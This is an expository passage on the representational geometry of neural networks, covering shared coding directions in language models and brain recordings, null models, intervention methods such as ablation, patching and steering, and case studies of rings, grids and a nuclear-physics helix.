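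The three-dimensional plots suggest a much tidier structure than the full-space scores do. In the sessions with inference, the two contexts form separate planes, and the lines that join the same word across contexts look roughly parallel. In the full space, a PS of 0.549 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, and 0.468 to about 62. Zeng and Wang drew the plots on the differences between the context, response and outcome averages, and these same axes turn equidistant points into a cube. The plots use the same axes for both groups, so a reader can compare how far apart their contexts are along those axes, but can't judge whether the lines are parallel in the full space.

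Zeng and Wang also regrouped the conditions as four words in two contexts, trained decoders for context on one pair of words and tested them on the other pair. Average CCGP was 0.754 without inference and 0.850 with it, almost as high as the decoding accuracy of 0.862. In the eight-condition analysis, CCGP was 0.666, much further below decoding accuracy. In most of that analysis's splits, the two held-out conditions involve different words, so the decoder is trained on some words in only one context and can learn to associate those words with that context. This probably lowered the score, much as negation lowered the score for tense in the rectangle.

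Zeng and Wang compare the models with recordings of neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala and two cortical areas of human patients, reported in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024) by Courellis and colleagues. By Zeng and Wang's account, context had an abstract geometry in the hippocampus before the stimulus mainly in sessions with inference. In the models, context CCGP at that stage was 0.884 even without inference. The prompt contains recent examples of the current rule, which may be enough to produce a shared context direction. A model can evidently have such a direction without applying the rule to new words.

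### Testing the context gains against chance

Bernardi and colleagues used two null models. In one, they separately shuffled each neuron's condition labels across trials, which removes almost all structure except how often each neuron fires. In the other, they moved the eight centroids to random positions with the same total variance and scrambled the noise around each one separately. For each score, they reported whichever null model gave the wider range of chance values. They also warn against treating the scores of the other splits as a null distribution, because the 35 splits overlap and all come from the same arrangement.

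For CCGP and PS, Zeng and Wang shuffled the order of the activation dimensions separately within each condition. This keeps each condition's values but breaks any direction the conditions share. The resulting scores are those expected from eight unrelated centroids, which is a low baseline for a model that represents the words and responses. For decoding accuracy, they shuffled the labels of the two groups.

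The comparison between sessions with and without inference used 10,000 shuffles of those session labels and a correction for the 35 splits. But inference was much more common in larger models, with a correlation of 0.83 between its frequency and the logarithm of the parameter count across the eleven models. Shuffling labels across all sessions doesn't separate the effect of inference from that of model size, so part of the gains in CCGP and PS may come from model size. Shuffling only among sessions of the same model would remove this problem.

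Comparing correct trials with errors in the same sessions also avoids this problem. Zeng and Wang found weaker context geometry on error trials, especially in PS. However, errors may be most common just after a switch, when the prompt still mostly reflects the old rule. In the monkey study, Bernardi and colleagues left out the first five trials after each switch, and context CCGP still fell on error trials, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They report no significant fall in decoding accuracy, but in the prefrontal area it fell by 0.063, almost as much as CCGP, with a standard deviation about three times as large. It is therefore hard to conclude that errors depend more on the shared direction than on whether context is decodable.

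Larger context differences could also have raised PS by reducing the effect of noise. Decoding accuracy rose by 0.133 after the word, so the contexts became easier to separate. The lower layers also call for caution, because decoding accuracy there rose significantly, from 0.346 to 0.449, but both values are worse than guessing. Whole blocks of trials were not held out for either decoding accuracy or CCGP, so training and test vectors could come from prompts that shared most of their recent text.

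### Training the geometry directly

Zeng and Wang next trained the models in two ways, each changing only a small set of added parameters. One method, fine-tuning, trained the models to predict the responses and outcomes in new sessions of the task, using made-up words different from those in the tests. Although this training did not target geometry, context CCGP across all layers rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and PS from 0.481 to 0.638.

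The other method, called GeoStruct, trained only the geometry. For each of the three variables, it computed the displacement $\Delta_i$ between the variable's two values at each of the four settings of the others, and penalised the angles between them. Apart from scaling, the loss has the form

$$L=\sum_{\text{variables}}\ \sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)\big).$$

| Training | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first inference trial |
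|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning on the task | 76.1% | 0.77 |
| GeoStruct | 43.2% | 0.63 |

GeoStruct directly trains the quantity that PS measures, except that the labels fix the pairing. A higher PS afterwards, or a plot with more parallel lines, shows only that the training worked. The improvement in behaviour is the informative result, because the loss did not train the model to predict any response. The size of the improvement depended on which layers GeoStruct was applied to. Applying it only to the lower third raised accuracy by 0.048, which was not significant after correction. Accuracy rose by 0.166 for the middle third and 0.206 for the upper third.

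However, the loss sorts the activations by the true context, correct response and outcome of every trial. This gives the model information about the hidden rule, so any improvement in behaviour could come from that information rather than from parallelism. A useful control would use the same labels to make the contexts easier to separate, without requiring parallel displacements. Another would enforce parallel displacements for scrambled labels. Fine-tuning changes behaviour and geometry together, so it can't show which one caused the other.

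Parallelism alone also doesn't seem to be enough for inference. Applying GeoStruct to the upper layers raised their PS to about 0.87, compared with 0.638 across all layers after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning produced inference in far more sessions.

### Nearly orthogonal codes with a shared decoder

Researchers often compare two representations by measuring how much their main dimensions overlap. This can make the representations look separate even when a decoder trained on one still works on the other. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 people who used a joystick to chase moving prey on a screen. Many of the neurons responded to the position of the player, the prey or both.

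The first ten principal components of the neurons' maps of the player's position held 70.7 percent of the variance in those maps, but only 12.4 percent of the variance in the maps of the position of the prey the player was chasing. An alignment index, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones, was 0.15. These two measures alone suggest that the hippocampus uses almost separate codes for the two positions, but linear decoders trained to read one position also worked on the other. CCGP tests for this kind of transfer.

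These results are compatible because a decoder trained on one representation can classify the other above chance even when their coding directions overlap only slightly. For a single pair of directions, the alignment index is the squared cosine, so 0.15 corresponds to a cosine of 0.39. Suppose two groups are 4 standard deviations apart in each representation, with the same midpoint. A decoder trained on one representation would classify the other with about 78 percent accuracy.

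Chericoni and colleagues also fitted a linear transformation from the player's maps to the prey's, which predicted held-out parts of the prey's maps with an $R^2$ of 0.29, well above the value for shuffled data. This is weaker evidence for a shared direction than CCGP, because the transformation can rotate one code into the other before comparing them. A decoder transfers without retraining only if both codes represent the variable along similar directions. Similarly, a plot that rotates each context separately to match their shapes can show that the contexts have similar geometry, but not that they share a coding direction.

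## Testing whether the model uses the plotted structure

A ring or grid of activations can exist in the full space and still have no effect on the model's output. The next component of the network multiplies each activation vector by a set of weights, and if those weights are zero along the directions of the ring, the output would be the same without it. Measuring distances or training decoders can't reveal this, because both describe only the activations. To find out whether the model uses a structure, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes as predicted.

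### Variance and importance

Suppose that a later component computes a single number $f=g\cdot x$ from an activation vector $x$. If $v_k$ are the principal components of the activations and $\lambda_k$ their variances, the variance of that number is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\sum_k\lambda_k\,(g\cdot v_k)^2 .$$

A component's contribution to the output of $f$ depends on its variance and on how strongly $f$ responds to it. Suppose two components have variances of 100 and 1, and $f$ gives them weights of 0.1 and 5. The first holds 99 percent of the variance in the activations, but the second produces 96 percent of the variance in the output. A plot of the first component would show nearly all of the spread in the activations but almost nothing that affects the output.

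Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found this kind of mismatch in networks trained to compute several features of each input. They tried to give every feature the same role in the task. The networks learned easy and hard features equally well, but the easy ones took up far more of the variance. Part of the reason is that networks usually learn easy features first. When the researchers trained a network to master the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more of the variance. The easy feature also had an advantage before training, because a linear decoder could read it from an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy.

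A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025), adds that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in many different ways. In a high-dimensional space, this tends to spread the feature's variance over more dimensions, and it makes networks trained on the same task look less alike. A feature's frequency in the data and its position in a sequence cause similar biases. Two models' maps may therefore agree mainly because the easiest features dominate both.

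An experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, suggests that the same thing happens in language models. They arranged the seven days of the week on a ring in scrambled order and gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B a long list of neighbouring pairs from it. With enough pairs, the model predicted neighbours on this ring well, but the first two principal components still showed the ordinary calendar ring. The scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth, so a standard two-dimensional plot would have missed it.

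### Four kinds of intervention

As before, let the columns of $V$ be the map axes, and let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. The matrix $Q=VV^{T}$ then keeps the part of a vector that lies in the plotted subspace. Researchers use four main edits:

| Edit | New activation vector | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace | $x-Q(x-\mu)$ | whether the output depends on it |
| Keep only the subspace | $\mu+Q(x-\mu)$ | whether it is enough by itself |
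| Move to a chosen point $z$ | $x+V\big(z-V^{T}(x-\mu)\big)$ | whether the output follows the position |
| Swap with another input $\tilde x$ | $x+Q(\tilde x-x)$ | whether it carries what distinguishes the two inputs |

Removing the plotted structure is the easiest edit to make, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If the months form a ring, removing the plane of the ring moves every month to the centre, where no real activation lies. The model might then fail because the edit removed information about the month, or because the edited activation is unlike any that normally occurs.

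Moving a point allows a more specific prediction. For the prompt "Five months after November is", moving November one step forward around the ring, to December's position, should change the answer from April to May. Merely damaging the activation would rarely produce that answer. Researchers can also feed points from all over the plane into the rest of the network and colour each point by the resulting output. Swapping in coordinates from another input uses only positions that occur in real inputs, but combining them with the rest of the original activation vector can still create an unusual activation.

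Keeping only the subspace works well when a few components carry nearly everything the model needs, but the result may hold only for the kind of input tested. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on nested brackets and on code completion, then simplified their internal states by dimensionality reduction or clustering. The simplified models matched the originals closely on inputs like the training data, but less well on tests of systematic generalisation. In some cases the original generalised and the simplified model failed, and in others the simplified model did better. A researcher who keeps only two components should therefore also test longer prompts, rarer words and other templates.

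The effect of each of the four edits depends on the layer at which it is made. Once a model has copied a month's position to later tokens, changing it at the original token may have no effect. The noise test of supervised MDS, for example, had less effect in later layers.

### Fair controls

The usual control is to remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. In a model with 4,096 activation dimensions, a random plane holds on average 0.05 percent of a vector's squared length, so removing it barely changes the vector. The plotted plane may hold half of the variance, so removing it would be a much larger edit even if the model made no special use of that plane.

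A control should therefore also match the size of the change. No plane captures more variance than the first two principal components, so a control with equal variance usually needs more dimensions, such as the third component and enough later ones to reach the same total. For a move or a swap, the researcher can add a random vector of the same length as the real edit. She should also compare that length with the typical distance between two inputs, since an edit five times as long moves the activations well outside their usual range.

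Scrambling the condition labels, the control proposed earlier for supervised MDS, is useful here too. The researcher should also test the edited model on other tasks. If moving a month changes the model's answers to questions about capital cities, or makes it worse at predicting ordinary text, the edit has changed more than the month.

### How an edit can succeed for the wrong reason

A swap can change the output through a direction that neither input normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023, and two coordinates are enough to show it. Let $u$ be +1 for plural sentences and −1 for singular ones, but let nothing later in the network depend on it. Let $w$ be 0 for every sentence, and let the output equal $w$. A researcher now swaps the part of the activation along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, giving the plural sentence $(1,0)$ the value from the singular sentence $(-1,0)$:

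$$(1,0)+v\,v^{T}\big((-1,0)-(1,0)\big)=(0,-1) .$$

The original network's output never depends on number, because $w$ is always zero. The change in output from 0 to −1 therefore does not show that the direction controls how the network handles number.

Principal components of the same activations can't cause this error, because $w$ doesn't vary and so gets no weight. The risk is greater when a researcher searches for the direction that changes the output most. Editing $u$ and $w$ separately would expose the problem here, but in a real model the researcher doesn't know the two parts in advance.

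An edit can also change the output by altering something correlated with the plotted variable. If the directions that span a ring of months also encode which word is present, moving a point changes the encoded word as well as the position. The output may then change as predicted even if the model never uses the circular arrangement.

### Days and months on a circle

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tested the rings that days and months form in model activations, using questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, close to guessing, although the researchers found circular arrangements of days and months in it too, so having a ring is not enough for a model to do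 the arithmetic.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers intervened at the token that names the day or month. They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle, moved the point to another day's position, and set the other directions to their average. In the early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points across the circle's plane, and the predicted day mostly changed with the point's angle.

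This is strong evidence that later parts of the model get the day of the week from this plane, but weaker evidence that the circular order matters. Moving Monday to Thursday's position tests only whether the model distinguishes the two days, so a circle fitted to the days in scrambled order might pass the same test. Comparing the correctly ordered and scrambled circles at points between the days would be more informative.

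### A grid from a random walk

In their main experiment, Park and colleagues placed 16 words with no obvious relation to one another, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. The prompt contained only a sequence of words from a random walk on the grid, in which each word was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. For each word, they averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over that word's occurrences among the last 50 tokens. When the prompt was long enough, the first two principal components of these averages at layer 26 showed the grid.

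To measure the effect in the full space, the researchers used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours on the grid and 0 for other pairs. The energy is low when neighbours are close together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly, and Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can use it. The order of events fits that account, but it doesn't show that one caused the other.

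They also ran a causal test, which they call preliminary. In 1,000 random prompts, they replaced the last word's coordinates on the first two or three components with those of each of the other words in turn. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new word.

| Edit | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Two components | 61% | 57% |
| Three components | 77% | 68% |
| Null intervention | 20% | 17% |
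| Random vector | 17% | 16% |

The plotted directions affect the predictions. The third component adds considerably to the effect, so the two-dimensional plot leaves out structure that the predictions depend on. Park and colleagues conclude only that the components have some causal role, and they don't say whether the random vector was as long as the real edits.

### Copying and neighbour averaging

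Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the grid in the same model and offered a simpler explanation. The model doesn't need a map to predict a valid next word. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, it can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears, and that is always a legal step. Language models have a well-known mechanism for this, called an induction circuit. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it, and induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word before. (A head is a unit that moves information between token positions.)

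Arditi tested this by setting the output of selected heads to zero:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not shown |
| 32 top induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| 32 top previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Without the induction heads, the model had a grid but performed poorly, so the grid alone doesn't produce good predictions. Without the previous-token heads, the model lost both the grid and most of its accuracy.

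The previous-token heads also suggest where the grid comes from. They mix each word's activation with that of the word before, which is always a neighbour. Averaging over many occurrences gives roughly the word's own vector plus the mean of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi simulated this with 16 random vectors $e_i$ in 4,096 dimensions:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j ,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The original vectors formed a shapeless cloud, but one round of mixing produced a clear grid. In this toy model, mixing raises the share of variance in the first two components from about 15 percent to about 37 percent. Neighbours contain parts of each other's vectors, and words two steps apart share parts of the vectors between them, so similarity fades with distance across the grid.

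Arditi acknowledges two problems with applying the simulation to Llama. A single head can't add an exact copy of the previous activation, and previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many words. The simulation shows that neighbour averaging is enough to produce a grid, but there may be other causes in Llama.

Neighbour averaging also changes how to interpret Park and colleagues' causal test. In the toy model, each map axis is a weighted sum of all 16 word vectors. Moving a point towards "milk" therefore adds the vectors of "milk" and the words around it, and subtracts those of words on the opposite side. An induction head might then look up what followed "milk" or its neighbours. The prediction would change in the right direction even if the model were copying word pairs rather than using the grid as a map.

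### Removing the grid and steering between graphs

Jack Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, argued that the geometry is part of how the copying works. Ransome combined the map axes from ten random walks on the same grid into a three-dimensional subspace and removed it. The probability the model assigned to valid next words fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, whereas it was 89.7 percent after removing a random three-dimensional subspace. Switching off 32 copying heads alone reduced the probability to 28 percent, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20 percent, close to the chance level of 18.8 percent.

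The model evidently depends on something in that subspace. But the control is very weak, because the random subspace would hold only about 0.07 percent of a vector's squared length. If the tested subspace also helps to identify the current word, removing it would disrupt copying too. Ransome's other results fit neighbour averaging. The subspaces from different walks were very similar when the words and their places stayed the same, but barely aligned when the same words moved to new places.

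In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed random walks on a grid and a ring in one prompt. When both used the same 16 words in equal proportion, each graph appeared in its own pair of components. Averaging over both sets of neighbours could also produce this separation, because the main patterns of a grid and a ring with unrelated word orders are usually close to orthogonal. So copying need not produce a single blend of the two, contrary to the researchers' argument. In a separate experiment with the ring, the plot became clearer with longer prompts, but the normalised energy rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, which is the wrong direction.

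Each intervention used two prompts, one from each graph, that ended in the same word. It replaced the whole activation vector at the last token of one prompt with the vector from the other. The score was 0 if the model's preference between the graphs didn't change and 1 if it switched completely. It was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. By layer 30 of 32, the vector probably almost determines the next word, so a complete switch there is little evidence of how the model chose it.

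The effect extended to neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the prompt that received the new vector. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against simple copying. But the vector came from a prompt with a 1,400-token walk on the other graph, where those words probably did appear side by side. The model could have copied the neighbours from that walk before the researchers transferred the vector.

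A second intervention added the average difference between grid and ring activations to the model's activations on 500 new ring prompts. Adding the difference once moved the preference by 0.087, and adding five times the difference moved it by 0.449. A random vector of the same length and a vector computed from shuffled graph labels both had almost no effect, though the shuffled-label vector was probably much shorter. The direction influences the output, but adding the difference once produced less than a tenth of the full switch in preference. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure work together. Their results are consistent with this but do not establish it.

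### Whether the model can use the layout

Tasks that a model can't solve by copying give better evidence. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the geometry in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They then added examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it, and asked the models to apply it to a new case. Two words that far apart never follow each other in the walk, so the model needs the layout to answer.

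The models did poorly, scoring around 40 percent at best, on the 4 by 4 grid. For a one-step rule on that grid, guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33 percent. The two-step rule has eight possible cases, and the prompt gave six examples. If all six were different, only three words would remain that appeared in neither the examples nor the question, so guessing one of those would also score 33 percent. When the prompt gave the grid coordinates explicitly, some models scored above 75 percent, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

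The models reliably predicted valid next words when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new turn, even though the geometry during the walk was just as clear. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely inert. In the rule task, however, the geometry was also weaker at the words in the examples, so the model may have failed to preserve the geometry rather than failed to use it.

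Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, report results that seem to favour a learned map. They gave Gemma 2 27B walks on a 6 by 6 grid and tested it on five-word walks whose four-word sequences had not appeared earlier in the prompt. Showing the exact test walk once near the start of the prompt hardly changed the model's preference for valid neighbours. But induction needs only pairs of words, and new five-word walks can consist entirely of familiar pairs. The path of the activations from word to word became straighter as the prompts got longer. Average straightness at five prompt lengths correlated at 0.99 with the scores for valid neighbours, but both could rise with prompt length without either causing the other.

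A direct test would leave one connection out of the walk. If "apple" and "bird" are neighbours on the grid but never appear next to each other in the walk, a model that has inferred the grid might still predict one after the other, while a model that only copies earlier pairs would not. If moving an activation along the plotted axes also made the model predict such missing neighbours, that would support the claim that it uses the grid itself.

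### A helix in a nuclear-physics network

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) studied a small network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The data covered 3,363 nuclei, and one target was the binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus into its protons and neutrons. The vectors representing these numbers followed a helix in their first three principal components.

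The researchers knew that principal component analysis can produce wave patterns from smooth data, and they tested the components in several ways. In one test, they kept only the first $k$ components at a layer, set the rest to zero and ran the rest of the network. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the accuracy. But binding energy is almost proportional to the total number of particles, so a single component that follows this trend could remove most of the error. The pattern also included a split between even and odd numbers, which smoothness alone wouldn't produce and which matches the known tendency of protons and neutrons to form pairs.

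A more specific test changed the helix itself. Kitouni and colleagues fitted the curve

$$r(t)=R\big[\cos(2\pi ft+\phi)\,a_1+\sin(2\pi ft+\phi)\,a_2\big]+Pt\,a_3+r_0$$

to the number vectors, where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are perpendicular directions. They then changed one parameter at a time. Increasing the length $P$ by 20 percent shifted the predicted energy per particle by a roughly constant amount. Changing the radius $R$ by 50 percent made the arcs in the predictions sharper or flatter, and doubling the frequency $f$ doubled the number of arcs. These distinct effects are better evidence than a general loss of accuracy would be, because each part of the shape changes a different part of the output. The researchers worked out the physical meaning of the effects afterwards, though, and they write that their understanding of how the helix produces the output is still incomplete.

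Kitouni and colleagues also compared components of the last hidden layer with terms from nuclear theory. The largest component resembled the term for the total number of particles. The seventh, which was much smaller, resembled the pairing term, but it would not appear in a plot of the first two or three components. They chose the matches by cosine similarity and judged them by eye, without reporting how similar the best match among many components and terms would be by chance. A formula fitted to two of the components predicted binding energies with a typical error of about 4,600 keV (thousand electronvolts), compared with 8,000 keV for the standard textbook formula.

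The helix also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that was normally part of training. Without it, the numbers still formed a continuous curve but not a helix, and the network predicted new nuclei about as well. So although the original network's predictions change when its helix is changed, a network can solve the same problem without one.
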